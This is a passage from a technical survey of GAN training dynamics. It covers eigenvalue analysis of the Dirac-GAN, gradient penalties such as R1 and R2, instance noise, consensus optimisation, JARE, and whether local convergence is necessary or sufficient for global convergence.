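where $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the singular vectors that span the $j$-th rotation. Each rotation averages the curvature of the directions it passes through. Suppose a discriminator has curvature 0.1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. The bound based on $q_{\min}$ guarantees a rate of only 0.0005, but if the coupling mixes the two directions equally, the actual rate is about 0.025. For randomly oriented couplings and curvature spread over many directions, the expected rate depends on the average curvature. In ordinary minimisation the smallest curvature sets the rate.

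If only a fixed number $r$ of directions have curvature, the convergence rate can still be tiny. Wang and Chizat's lower bound on the rate then scales as $n^{-1-2/r}$, where $n$ is the number of parameters per player, and their simulations show the same scaling. For $r = 1$ this is $n^{-3}$, so a thousandfold increase in parameters would slow training by a factor of a billion.

Finite steps change the picture differently for each training rule. If $\rho$ is the rate of a rotation in the limit of small steps and $\sigma$ is its speed, the squared distance changes per step by approximately these factors:

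| Rule | Factor per step |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | $1 - 2h\rho + h^2\sigma^2$ |
| Alternating | $1 - 2h\rho$ |
| Extragradient | $1 - 2h\rho - h^2\sigma^2$ |

This explains why alternating training tolerates much larger steps in the scaling example, where $\rho = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 1/3$.

### Phase transitions with a kernel discriminator

*Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) calculates all the eigenvalues for a richer discriminator. This discriminator can be any function built from smooth bumps of width $\sigma$, as in a kernel method. Very wide neural networks resemble kernel methods. The data are isolated points, too far apart for a bump at one to reach another. The generator has no network and moves its own points directly. The loss is the Wasserstein loss with a penalty $\tfrac\delta2\|D\|^2$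 on the discriminator.

Consider a data point of mass $m$ with $N$ generated points near it, each of mass $\tilde m$, and let $\Delta = m - N\tilde m$ be the mass still missing. With equal learning rates $h$, the eigenvalues of one training step are $1 - h\nu$, where $\nu$ is either $\delta$ or a solution of

$$\nu^2 - (\delta + g)\,\nu + k = 0, \qquad g = \frac{\tilde m\Delta}{\delta\sigma^2}, \qquad k = \frac{\tilde m m}{\sigma^2}.$$

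The case $\nu = g$ also occurs when $N > 1$, and it is again a spring with friction. The penalty provides the discriminator's share $\delta$ of the friction, and $g$ is the generator's curvature. If mass is missing, the equilibrium discriminator is nonzero, with a bump at the data point that attracts the generated points.

Training behaviour changes abruptly with the width of the bumps, $\sigma$. For $N = 1$, Becker and colleagues use $m = 1$, $\tilde m = 0.8$ and $h = 0.01$. With $\delta = 1$, training converges without oscillating when $\sigma$ is above about 1.7, with oscillations between 1.7 and 0.09, and without them again between 0.09 and about 0.03. Below that, it diverges. Narrowing the bumps speeds up convergence only down to $\sigma = 0.4$. Below that width, the slowest part of the error decays at the rate $\delta$ regardless of $\sigma$, until the steps become too large for the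 narrow bumps. In simulations with small learning rates, a generated point that started near its target approached it at almost exactly the predicted speed.

Becker and colleagues state that training is locally stable if and only if

$$h < \min\left\{\frac2\delta,\ \frac2g,\ \frac{\delta+g}{k}\right\},$$

and they drop the limit $2/g$ when $N = 1$. Without it the condition is too generous. For $\delta = 1$, $g = 10$ and $k = 12.5$ it would allow $h = 0.5$, but one of the solutions is $\nu \approx 9.7$, so the error would grow almost fourfold per step.

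When several generated points share a data point, the eigenvalue $\nu = g$ determines whether they stay together. If their total mass is too large, $g$ is negative and the equilibrium is unstable, so the points can drift apart and leave the data point. If the masses match exactly, as they do when the generator reproduces the data, $g = 0$ and one eigenvalue of the training step equals 1. This is because moving two generated points apart by equal amounts leaves their average position unchanged, so to first order the discriminator does not respond. The Jacobian test is then inconclusive, even though the generator is perfect and the discriminator has a penalty.

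## A GAN that does not converge even locally, and the penalties that repair it

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem assumes that all generators near the equilibrium can produce values in exactly the same region as the data. Mescheder and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails and training does not converge even locally. Their example, the Dirac-GAN, has one parameter per player and is named after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point.

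### The Dirac-GAN

All the data lie at 0. The generator ignores its noise and always outputs $\theta$, and the discriminator is $D(x) = \psi x$. The objective is

$$V(\theta, \psi) = f(0) + f(-\psi\theta),$$

and in the limit of small steps training follows

$$\dot\theta = \psi f'(-\psi\theta), \qquad \dot\psi = -\theta f'(-\psi\theta).$$

Since $f'$ is never zero, the only stationary point is $\theta = \psi = 0$. It is a Nash equilibrium because $V = 2f(0)$ whenever either parameter is zero. The Jacobian there is

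$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & f'(0) \\ -f'(0) & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $\pm f'(0)\,i$, or $\pm 0.5i$ for the logistic loss. The Jacobian test is inconclusive, but a direct calculation settles the matter:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\theta^2 + \psi^2\right) = 2\theta\psi f'(-\psi\theta) - 2\psi\theta f'(-\psi\theta) = 0.$$

The parameters circle the equilibrium forever, however close to it they start. Their gradient field is the bilinear game's field multiplied by $f'(-\psi\theta)$, which changes how fast they move but not the path they follow. The logistic loss therefore does no better here than the Wasserstein loss. Its curvature damps the discriminator but also makes the generator's problem concave, and the two effects cancel over each orbit.

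Each simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1 + h^2 f'(-\psi\theta)^2$, so training spirals outwards from any starting point and at any step size. Near the equilibrium, with the logistic loss and $h = 0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of about 3.5 in 1,000 steps.

For alternating training with $n_G$ generator steps and $n_D$ discriminator steps per round, the eigenvalues of one round have absolute value 1 as long as

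$$h\,f'(0)\sqrt{n_G n_D} \le 2.$$

With the logistic loss, this allows $h$ up to 4 when the generator and discriminator take one step each, but only up to about 1.8 when the discriminator takes five steps per generator step. Training diverges above the limit. Below it, the linear analysis is again inconclusive, and in Mescheder and colleagues' simulations the parameters moved in stable cycles and showed no sign of converging.

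The GAN fails to converge because the discriminator can still have a nonzero slope when the generator is exactly right. At $\theta = 0$ the real and generated samples coincide, so the discriminator gets no gradient and its slope does not change. A nonzero slope then pushes the generator away, which causes the same overshooting as in the scaling example with the Wasserstein loss.

### Which assumption fails, and whether images satisfy it

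The Dirac-GAN violates the equal-support assumption because a generator with $\theta = 0.01$ produces the value 0.01, which never occurs in the data. It also violates the relaxed version. The equilibrium discriminator gives nearby samples a score of zero, as that version requires, but the average of $D^2$ over the data is zero for every $\psi$, while over the samples it is $\theta^2\psi^2$, so the two averages have different flat directions. In the spring analogy from the previous section, the discriminator has no friction because the data point's score is zero for every $\psi$.

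A richer discriminator would not measure the difference between the distributions any better, because with the logistic loss the maximum of $V$ over $\psi$ is already the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to constants.

In one dimension, the position of the data affects convergence. If the data point lies at $m \neq 0$, its score depends on $\psi$. With the logistic loss, this dependence provides friction of $m^2/2$, and training converges locally even though the supports still differ. In two or more dimensions, moving the data point does not remove the problem. Nie and Patel's eigenvalues for the shifted Gaussian, at variance zero, include $\pm 0.5i$ for every direction perpendicular to the data point's position.

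Image data may well resemble this case. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. At this resolution, Mescheder and colleagues' generator takes 256 noise values as input, so its samples lie on a surface of at most 256 dimensions. Photographs probably also lie close to a low-dimensional surface, since almost all combinations of pixel values look like static. A small change in the generator's weights can then move its surface off the data surface. The discriminator's slope at right angles to the data surface plays the role of $\psi$, because it pushes the generator's samples in that direction even though the real images do not determine it.

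### Instance noise

One remedy is to blur both distributions by adding independent Gaussian noise to every real and generated sample, a technique known as instance noise. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the Jacobian of the Dirac-GAN becomes

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & f'(0) \\ -f'(0) & 2f''(0)\sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = f''(0)\sigma^2 \pm \sqrt{f''(0)^2\sigma^4 - f'(0)^2}.$$

If $f''(0) < 0$, both eigenvalues have negative real parts for every $\sigma > 0$, so training converges locally for small enough steps. The discriminator now receives real samples on both sides of 0, and a discriminator with nonzero slope scores some of them badly.

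The rotation stops at the critical variance $\sigma^2 = |f'(0)/f''(0)|$, which is 2 for the logistic loss. Both eigenvalues are then $-1/2$. With step size $h = 2$, two simultaneous steps remove the error to first order, which explains why Mescheder and colleagues obtain quadratic convergence at this setting.

Instance noise does not help the Wasserstein loss. There $f''(0) = 0$, and noise with mean zero leaves the average scores unchanged.

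### Zero-centred gradient penalties

Kevin Roth and colleagues approximated instance noise in 2017 by a penalty on the slope of the discriminator. The penalty is zero-centred, meaning that it pulls the slope towards zero. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is $\psi$ everywhere, so in its simplest form the discriminator maximises $V - \tfrac\gamma2\psi^2$. This puts $-\gamma$ in the last entry of the Jacobian, and the eigenvalues are

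$$\lambda = -\frac\gamma2 \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}.$$

Training converges locally for every $\gamma > 0$, even with the Wasserstein loss. The critical weight is $\gamma = 2f'(0)$, which is 1 for the logistic loss and 2 for the Wasserstein loss.

With the logistic loss, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ has the same effect on the eigenvalues as a penalty of weight $\sigma^2/2$, so the two critical values agree. Beyond the critical value, the extra damping slows training, and at $\gamma = 10$ the final approach to the equilibrium is 20 times slower than at $\gamma = 1$.

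In the limit of small steps, the penalty also makes training converge globally here, by the same argument as for the penalised scaling example. Mescheder and colleagues claim only local convergence, a result they extend to other GANs.

### Other modifications of the Dirac-GAN

The Wasserstein GAN caps the discriminator's slope, for instance at $|\psi| \le 1$. The cap has no effect near the equilibrium, so training with a fixed number of discriminator steps reduces to the bilinear game there and does not converge.

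Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues replaced the cap with a penalty in a method called WGAN-GP. In the Dirac-GAN it becomes

$$\tfrac\gamma2\left(|\psi| - 1\right)^2,$$

which pulls the slope towards 1 or $-1$ instead of 0. That is sensible while the distributions differ, but at the equilibrium the slope should be zero. Close to the equilibrium every discriminator step has a length of about $h\gamma$, so the parameters cannot settle there. DRAGAN, the penalty that Kodali and colleagues proposed, fails for a similar reason.

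Consensus optimisation is the stabilised method that Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger introduced in *The Numerics of GANs*. Both players pay a penalty of $\tfrac\gamma2\|v\|^2$, where $v$ is the training field. The eigenvalues become

$$\lambda = -\gamma f'(0)^2 \pm f'(0)\,i,$$

so training converges for small steps, although it keeps rotating whatever the weight. The drawback is that the method can also attract training to points that are not equilibria of the game, which Mescheder and colleagues expect to matter for deep networks.

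The alternative generator loss $-\mathbb{E}\,f(D(G(z)))$ is a borderline case. It leaves the eigenvalues at $\pm f'(0)\,i$, but the two terms in the rate of change of the distance no longer cancel:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\theta^2 + \psi^2\right) = 2\theta\psi\left[f'(\psi\theta) - f'(-\psi\theta)\right] \le 0.$$

With the logistic loss, the squared distance $r^2$ shrinks near the equilibrium at a rate of $r^4/8$, averaged over a turn, so the distance falls only as $1/\sqrt t$. Reducing the distance from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 79,000 units of training time, or 6,300 turns. A gradient penalty with $\gamma = 1$ cuts this to fewer than 10 units.

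Even this slow convergence fails when simultaneous training uses a finite step size $h$. Each step adds about $h^2r^2/4$ to the squared distance $r^2$, which balances the inward drift at $r = \sqrt{2h}$. With $h = 0.1$, the parameters end up orbiting at a distance of about 0.45.

### A local theorem without equal supports

Mescheder and colleagues turn the penalty on $\psi$ into two penalties for general GANs:

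$$R_1 = \frac\gamma2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right], \qquad R_2 = \frac\gamma2\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right].$$

$R_1$ penalises the discriminator's slope at real samples, and $R_2$ penalises it at generated ones. Both are added only to the discriminator's loss. In the scaling example $R_1$ equals $\tfrac{2\gamma}{3}w^2$, so there too it provides the damping that the Wasserstein loss lacks.

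Their Theorem 4.1 makes three assumptions about the equilibrium:

1. The generator reproduces the data distribution, and the discriminator is zero on the data and in a neighbourhood around them.
2. The loss satisfies $f'(0) \neq 0$ and $f''(0) < 0$.
3. The equivalent equilibria of each player form a smooth family, which may be curved. In every discriminator direction that leaves its family, the average of $D^2 + \|\nabla_x D\|^2$ over the data has a nonzero second derivative. Every generator direction that leaves its family changes $\mathbb{E}_\theta[\nabla_\psi D]$ to first order.

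With either penalty, simultaneous and alternating training then converge locally to the set of equilibria at an exponential rate if the step sizes are small enough. Unlike Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, this one does not assume equal supports, and it allows curved families of equilibria and covers finite step sizes.

The proof keeps the form of the Jacobian from the previous section and adds one term to the discriminator's curvature:

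$$Q \;\to\; Q + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\nabla_{\psi,x}D\,\nabla_{\psi,x}D^\top\right].$$

$Q$ measures how the scores of the data points change with $\psi$, and the new term measures how the slopes at those points change. In the Dirac-GAN only the slope changes, and the new term equals $\gamma$. At the equilibrium $R_1$ and $R_2$ contribute the same term, so any weighted average of them works too. The theorem extends to the Wasserstein loss if the third assumption uses only the slope.

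The theorem applies only when the training field is smooth, so it does not strictly cover the image networks Mescheder and colleagues use, whose leaky ReLU activations change slope abruptly at zero. Mescheder and colleagues also leave open what happens when the generator cannot match the data exactly, and what effect finite samples have.

### Which methods converge locally

Mescheder and colleagues summarise the results for GANs in which the data and the generated samples both have densities, and for the general case, in which they may also lie on lower-dimensional surfaces.

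| Method | With densities | General case |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein GAN | No | No |
| WGAN-GP | No | No |
| DRAGAN | Yes | No |
| Instance noise | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimisation | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty of Roth and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| $R_1$ or $R_2$ | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means that local convergence can fail, as in the Dirac-GAN, not that it always does. Mescheder and colleagues describe two ways in which training without a penalty can still converge.

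An energy solution is an equilibrium where the discriminator keeps a peak at the data. With $D(x) = \psi_1x^2 + \psi_2x$ in the Dirac-GAN, every point with $\theta = \psi_2 = 0$ and $\psi_1 < 0$ is an equilibrium that attracts nearby training. The peak gives the generator's loss curvature, which acts like a penalty of weight $|\psi_1|$ when the loss is logistic. If the peak is too sharp for the step size, training diverges.

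The other requires data features rich enough to reveal any change in the generator. For example, the discriminator $D(x) = \psi e^x$ gives the data point the score $\psi$ instead of 0, which restores the friction. With the logistic loss, the eigenvalues are then about $-0.25 \pm 0.43i$. Mescheder and colleagues consider such solutions hard to find for high-dimensional data.

### Experiments with the penalties

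In two dimensions, one can estimate the distance between the generated and true distributions directly. Mescheder and colleagues trained six small architectures on four distributions and compared no penalty, $R_1$, $R_2$, and WGAN-GP with one or five discriminator steps. They ran each method for 50,000 iterations with several optimiser settings and kept the best setting for each. $R_1$ and $R_2$ performed about equally well, and slightly better than the others.

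The margin may be modest because training without a penalty and WGAN-GP can do well without reaching the kind of equilibrium that the theorem describes. On data arranged in a circle, both led to energy solutions, while the penalties led to a discriminator that was zero around the data, as the theorem assumes.

The differences were larger on images. Without a penalty, training was unstable on CIFAR-10. Training a single GAN on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, quickly led to mode collapse. With $R_1$, the ImageNet model trained stably at 128 by 128 pixels and reached an inception score of about 30. $R_1$ also allowed training on faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels without starting from smaller images.

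WGAN-GP does not converge on the Dirac-GAN, but it worked well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it scored lower than $R_1$. Mescheder and colleagues suggest that it may orbit the equilibrium closely enough to give good images, or that it may have reached one of the other stable solutions. Behavior on the Dirac-GAN is therefore a poor predictor of image quality by itself.

### When local convergence is too slow

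Data that almost lie on a surface cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and a small standard deviation $s$, instead of sitting at a single point, and the generator shifts noise of the same width. With the logistic loss, the eigenvalues are then the same as those with instance noise of variance $s^2$, so their real part is $-s^2/4$ and their imaginary part is close to $\pm 0.5$.

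Training now converges locally, but simultaneous training needs a step size $h < 2s^2$. For $s = 0.1$ the best step size is 0.01, and even then reducing the error tenfold takes about 184,000 steps. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger warned of this problem in 2017 and found eigenvalues near the imaginary axis for a ring of narrow Gaussians.

The number of steps needed depends heavily on the training rule. In the same example, alternating training with $h = 1$ needs only about 920 steps for a tenfold reduction.

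Nie and Patel call a large ratio of imaginary to real part the phase factor. Their second cause of slow convergence, the conditioning factor, is a large ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues in magnitude. It appears in their shifted Gaussian GAN when the data mean is far from zero. With a mean of length 10 and small variance, two of the eigenvalues are about $-50$ and $-0.005$. The first requires $h < 0.04$, and at that step size the error component associated with the second shrinks by only 0.02% per step, so reducing it tenfold takes about 11,500 steps. Alternating training does not help, because this part of the motion has no rotation.

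$R_1$ addresses only the first cause. It adds $\gamma$ to the friction in every direction, which helps where friction is too low but hurts where it is already too high. Nie and Patel prove that consensus optimisation and two related penalties, including Nagarajan and Kolter's, also fail to fix both causes at once.

Their own method, JARE (short for Jacobian regularisation), makes each player pay for the size of the other player's gradient. The generator minimises $V + \tfrac\gamma2\|\nabla_\psi V\|^2$, and the discriminator maximises $V - \tfrac\gamma2\|\nabla_\theta V\|^2$. In the shifted Gaussian GAN the eigenvalues become

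$$\lambda = \tfrac14\left[-(\beta^2 + \gamma) \pm \sqrt{(\beta^2 + \gamma)^2 - \gamma^2 - 4}\,\right],$$

where $\beta^2$ is the variance $\sigma^2$ in directions at right angles to the mean $m$, and $\sigma^2 + \|m\|^2$ along it. As $\gamma$ grows, all eigenvalues approach $-\gamma/4$, so both ratios improve. For $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and a mean of length 10, simultaneous training needs about 184,000 steps per tenfold reduction without a penalty, 530 with $\gamma = 10$ and 16 with $\gamma = 100$. The step size must shrink as $\gamma$ grows, but the better ratios more than make up for it in this range.

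In a general GAN, the eigenvalues for large $\gamma$ depend only on the coupling between the players. JARE therefore cannot help if the coupling is much stronger in some directions than in others. On the Dirac-GAN, JARE has the same eigenvalues as consensus optimisation.

Nie and Patel tested JARE on CIFAR-10 in six combinations of architecture and optimiser. Consensus optimisation and spectral normalisation, which limits the size of each layer's weights, did well in the architectures designed for them and poorly in others. JARE was more consistent, but it needs second derivatives, which Nie and Patel see as an obstacle to using it at large scale.

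### The relativistic loss needs the same penalties

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, combine $R_1$ and $R_2$ with a different objective. In the relativistic loss, the discriminator compares each generated sample with a real one:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\, f\left(D(x) - D(G(z))\right).$$

The relativistic objective is meant to prevent mode collapse. With the usual objective, the generator can succeed by moving all its samples just across one boundary between real and fake. Earlier work had shown that the relativistic objective has no bad local minima of this kind, but not that gradient training reaches a good minimum.

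On the Dirac-GAN the relativistic objective is $f(-\psi\theta)$, which differs from the usual one only by the constant $f(0)$. The gradients are identical, so training circles the equilibrium without a penalty and converges locally with one. (The eigenvalue formula that Huang and colleagues print lacks the square on $f'(0)$, although their matrix implies it.)

They also adapt Theorem 4.1. Since only differences between scores matter, the equilibrium discriminator may take any constant value around the data, not just zero, and the third assumption uses score differences. Either penalty is then enough for local convergence.

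In practice, $R_1$ alone was not enough to stabilize training. Huang and colleagues used it to train small networks on the dataset of stacked digits with 1,000 modes, and training diverged early under both objectives. For the relativistic loss, no $R_1$ weight between 0.1 and 100 prevented this. The discriminator's gradients exploded on generated samples, where $R_1$ has no direct effect. Near the equilibrium, real and generated samples coincide, so either penalty controls the gradients on both, but at the start of training the samples are far apart.

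With both penalties training was stable. The usual objective then covered 693 of the 1,000 modes, and the relativistic one covered all of them.

Their full model, R3GAN, combines this loss with a modern convolutional architecture. They measure quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares image features of real and generated samples and is lower for better models. R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on faces at 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier GAN. It reached 2.09 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels with one pass through the network, while the diffusion model EDM scored 2.23 with 79 passes.

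The loss accounts for only a small part of the gain. In shorter runs on faces, Huang and colleagues started from a stripped-down StyleGAN2 that already used $R_1$. Changing the loss lowered the FID from 12.46 to 11.65, and the new architecture lowered it to 7.05. They argue that the stable loss allowed them to change the architecture so freely. They had not yet tested the model on ImageNet at higher resolutions or on generating images from text.

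### Learning from an averaged generator

All the penalties so far depend on the discriminator or on the players' gradients. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026) damps the generator instead. Many GANs keep a moving average of the generator's weights and use it to produce the final images, but the average doesn't affect training. A self-distilling GAN also penalizes the generator for differing from its averaged copy on the same noise.

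In the Dirac-GAN, let $\phi$ be the moving average of $\theta$, $\alpha$ the weight of the penalty and $\eta$ the speed at which the average follows. With equal learning rates and $c = f'(0)$, the linearised training is

$$\dot\theta = c\psi - \alpha(\theta - \phi), \qquad \dot\psi = -c\theta, \qquad \dot\phi = \eta(\theta - \phi),$$

and the eigenvalues solve

$$\lambda^3 + (\alpha + \eta)\lambda^2 + c^2\lambda + \eta c^2 = 0.$$

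By a standard test for cubic equations, all the real parts are negative exactly when $(\alpha + \eta)c^2 > \eta c^2$, which holds for every $\alpha > 0$. Training therefore converges locally with either loss. Without the penalty, the averaged generator has a narrower orbit than the active one, but neither converges.

If the average follows the generator very quickly, it stays so close that the penalty has little effect. Very slow averaging lets the penalty damp the rotation well, but one eigenvalue is then about $-\eta$, so training cannot converge faster than old values decay out of the average.

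Nowinowski and Krawiec use a perceptual loss, computed from a pretrained network's features, to compare the two generators' images. On faces at 256 by 256 pixels, the FID fell from 4.00 to 3.50 for a version of StyleGAN2 and from 3.90 to 3.15 for ProjectedGAN, another convolutional model. For the transformer-based StyleNAT, it rose slightly from 2.17 to 2.27. The image generated from a given noise vector also changed less between checkpoints, as one would expect if the penalty damps oscillation.

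The perceptual loss increased training time by 51% to 59% for the two convolutional models. A simpler pixel-by-pixel comparison increased it by 12% to 18% and achieved most or all of the improvement in FID on faces. The proof assumes a linearised Dirac-GAN, infinitely small steps and a quadratic penalty, so it doesn't cover either version for real networks.

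## Whether global convergence requires local convergence

Nie and Patel study GANs near their equilibria because they regard local convergence as "a necessary condition of global convergence" that is easier to analyse. They object that the global theorems need either a convex-concave objective or an optimal discriminator.

If a game has one equilibrium and the training rule is fixed, it follows almost immediately that global convergence requires local convergence, because training that reaches the equilibrium from every starting point also reaches it from nearby ones. Local analysis can therefore rule out global convergence. For example, plain gradient training on the Dirac-GAN circles the only equilibrium however close it starts, so it does not converge globally.

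An unstable eigenvalue is just as decisive. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, cite a theorem of Daskalakis and Panageas for simultaneous training on smooth objectives with small enough steps. If the linearised update at an equilibrium has an eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value, the starts from which training converges to that equilibrium have total volume zero. Take the game

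$$V(x, y) = \tfrac14x^4 - \tfrac12x^2 + xy,$$

which $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises. It comes from Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex-Non-Concave Min-Max Optimization*. Its only stationary point is the origin, where the Jacobian $A$ has the eigenvalues $0.5 \pm 0.87i$, so a calculation with a two-by-two matrix rules out global convergence. In the limit of small steps, training on this game is the van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustained oscillation. Every run that starts away from the origin approaches the same cycle, on which $x$ swings between about $-1.16$ and $1.16$.

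The training rule must be fixed down to its step size. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, add a small term to the bilinear game:

$$V(x, y) = xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12y^2 - \tfrac14y^4\right).$$

The origin is again the only stationary point, and its eigenvalues have real part $\varepsilon/2$. With shrinking steps, even extragradient ends up on a cycle of radius about 1.15. But with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a constant step size of 0.1, extragradient multiplies small distances from the origin by about 0.996 per step, so it converges to the origin when it starts nearby. This convergence is undesirable because the origin is a local minimum for the maximising player. Zhang and colleagues also find that extragradient and its optimistic variant can diverge with very small steps and converge with larger ones.

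### Where necessity fails

Global convergence requires every start to lead to some equilibrium, so individual equilibria may repel. The Dirac-GAN with the discriminator $D(x) = \psi_1x^2 + \psi_2x$ is an example. Its equilibria are the points with $\theta = \psi_2 = 0$ and any $\psi_1$. In the limit of small steps,

$$\dot\theta = (2\psi_1\theta + \psi_2)f', \qquad \dot\psi_2 = -\theta f', \qquad \dot\psi_1 = -\theta^2f',$$

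with $f'$ evaluated at $-D(\theta)$. The sum $\theta^2 + \psi_2^2 + 2\psi_1^2$ stays constant, so each run moves on an ellipsoid. Since $\psi_1$ never rises, every run that does not start at an equilibrium ends at the bottom of its ellipsoid, where $\theta = 0$ and $\psi_1 < 0$. A run from $\theta = 0.1$, $\psi_2 = 0$, $\psi_1 = 1$ ends at $\psi_1 \approx -1.0025$. Training converges from every start, although all the equilibria with $\psi_1 > 0$ repel it.

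Global convergence still requires a weaker local condition when there are finitely many equilibria. If every starting point leads to one of them, at least one equilibrium must attract a set of starting points with positive volume. By the theorem that Jin and colleagues cite, that equilibrium cannot have an unstable eigenvalue.

Global theorems about averaged iterates do not require the last iterate to converge locally. In the bilinear game with bounded parameters, the average converges from every starting point, while the parameters themselves do not. Outside convex-concave games, the average can settle at a point that is not even stationary, as runs plotted by Hsieh and colleagues show.

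Passing the Jacobian test is not necessary either. Mescheder and colleagues prove that training the Dirac-GAN with the alternative generator loss, which does not pass the test, converges slowly in the limit of small steps.

Even with a single equilibrium, there is a gap between reaching it and being stable near it. Local convergence in the strict sense also requires training that starts nearby to stay nearby. Let $x$ be an angle on a circle that follows

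$$\dot x = 1 - \cos x.$$

The speed is positive everywhere except at 0, so every path moves forwards and converges to 0. A path that starts just behind 0 approaches it directly, but one that starts just ahead of 0 first goes all the way round the circle. Since $\cot(x/2)$ falls at the constant rate 1, a path from $x = 0.1$ takes about 20 units of time to reach the far side and another 20 to return to within 0.1 of 0. The closer a path starts ahead of 0, the longer it takes to return.

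Games can contain this motion, because any continuous dynamical system is simultaneous gradient training on some set of losses, as Letcher notes. With one parameter per player and polar coordinates $r$ and $\phi$, the system

$$\dot r = r(1 - r^2), \qquad \dot\phi = 1 - r\cos\phi$$

takes every start except the origin to the point $r = 1$, $\phi = 0$. Starts just ahead of that point on the circle still go all the way round first. The two losses do not sum to zero, so the example does not settle whether a GAN with a single shared objective could behave this way.

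Finally, a global theorem that assumes an optimal discriminator applies to a different training rule from ordinary gradient training. In the Dirac-GAN with the Wasserstein loss and the slope capped at $|\psi| \le 1$, a generator trained against the best discriminator minimises $|\theta|$, so it moves towards 0 at constant speed from every start. Ordinary gradient training on the same objective does not converge even locally. Jin and colleagues prove a more general result for gradient steps against a nearly optimal opponent, assuming only that the objective is smooth and has bounded gradients. After $T$ steps, the expected squared gradient of a smoothed version of $M$, the function that the minimising player faces, is of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to the opponent's error. This holds from any start and without convexity, but it guarantees only a nearly stationary point of $M$,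 which may be a poor solution.

### Why the local question is easier

To prove convergence, it helps to have a quantity that falls throughout training. Near an equilibrium that passes the Jacobian test, linear algebra supplies one. In the scaling example with the logistic loss, let $e = a - 1$ and look for a quadratic function of $e$ and $w$ that falls at the rate $e^2 + w^2$ under the linearised dynamics. Its three coefficients solve three linear equations, which give

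$$W = 10.45\,e^2 + 3ew + 10w^2, \qquad \dot W = -(e^2 + w^2) + \text{terms of third order}.$$

Close to the equilibrium the third-order terms are too small to matter, so $W$ falls all the way to zero.

A global convergence proof needs a quantity that decreases along every path, however far from equilibrium. The function $H$ is such a quantity in the penalised scaling example, but there is no general method for finding one, and some games have none. Letcher defines a measure of progress as a continuous function, bounded below, that decreases at every step unless the algorithm is at a fixed point. In the games Letcher constructs around a strict maximum, no reasonable algorithm with bounded iterates has a measure of progress.

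Hsieh and colleagues prove that if an equilibrium passes the local test, simultaneous, alternating, extragradient and optimistic training all converge to it when training starts in a fixed neighbourhood of it. Convergence holds even with noisy gradients, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, provided the step sizes start small enough and shrink at a suitable rate.

Nie and Patel are right that the local question is more tractable, but the local theorems also need strong assumptions. To write down the Jacobian, Nagarajan and Kolter as well as Mescheder and colleagues assume a generator that reproduces the data exactly. Berard, Gidel and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020).

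### From local back to global

Local convergence does not imply global convergence. In the scaling example with the logistic loss, both equilibria attract nearby training, yet a run that starts at $a = 0$ reaches neither. The generator is stuck there, while the discriminator follows

$$\dot w = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x^2}{1 + e^{wx^2}}\right] > 0.$$

For large $w$ the right side is about $0.34\,w^{-3/2}$, so $w$ grows roughly like $0.94\,t^{2/5}$, slowly but without limit.

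These starts form a line, and a random start falls on it with probability 0. Training that starts close to the line moves away from it, because $a$ grows at the rate $aw/3$ while $a$ is small. Starting from $a = 0.001$ and $w = 0$, the generator takes roughly 18 units of training time to bring $a$ near 1.

The failure can be much larger in other systems. What matters is the region of attraction, the set of starts from which training converges to a given equilibrium, and the Jacobian test says nothing about its size. The system

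$$\dot x = -x + \frac{x^3}{\rho^2}$$

has the eigenvalue $-1$ at 0 for every $\rho > 0$, but its region of attraction is exactly $|x| < \rho$. Letcher's games with a strict minimum that training rarely reaches exploit the same freedom.

Hsieh and colleagues give an example with a simple polynomial objective:

$$V(x, y) = x(y - 0.45) + \varphi(x) - \varphi(y), \qquad \varphi(z) = \tfrac14z^2 - \tfrac12z^4 + \tfrac16z^6.$$

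The stationary point near $(0.08, 0.41)$ has eigenvalues of about $-0.04 \pm 0.91i$, so it attracts nearby training runs. But an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels runs that approach from outside. These runs end on a larger, attracting cycle that contains no stationary point. Hsieh and colleagues call the stationary point desirable, but it is not a local Nash equilibrium, because the second derivative of $V$ in $y$ is about $0.37$ there, which puts the maximising player at a local minimum.

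For GANs, the size of the region is known only in special cases. In the penalised scaling example with the Wasserstein loss, the equilibrium at $a = 1$ attracts the whole half-plane $a > 0$ in the limit of small steps. In the two-Gaussian GAN, ordinary training failed from more than half of the random starts. Letcher and Hsieh et al. both say it is an open question whether large GANs have attracting cycles like those in the constructed games.

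### What counts as a solution

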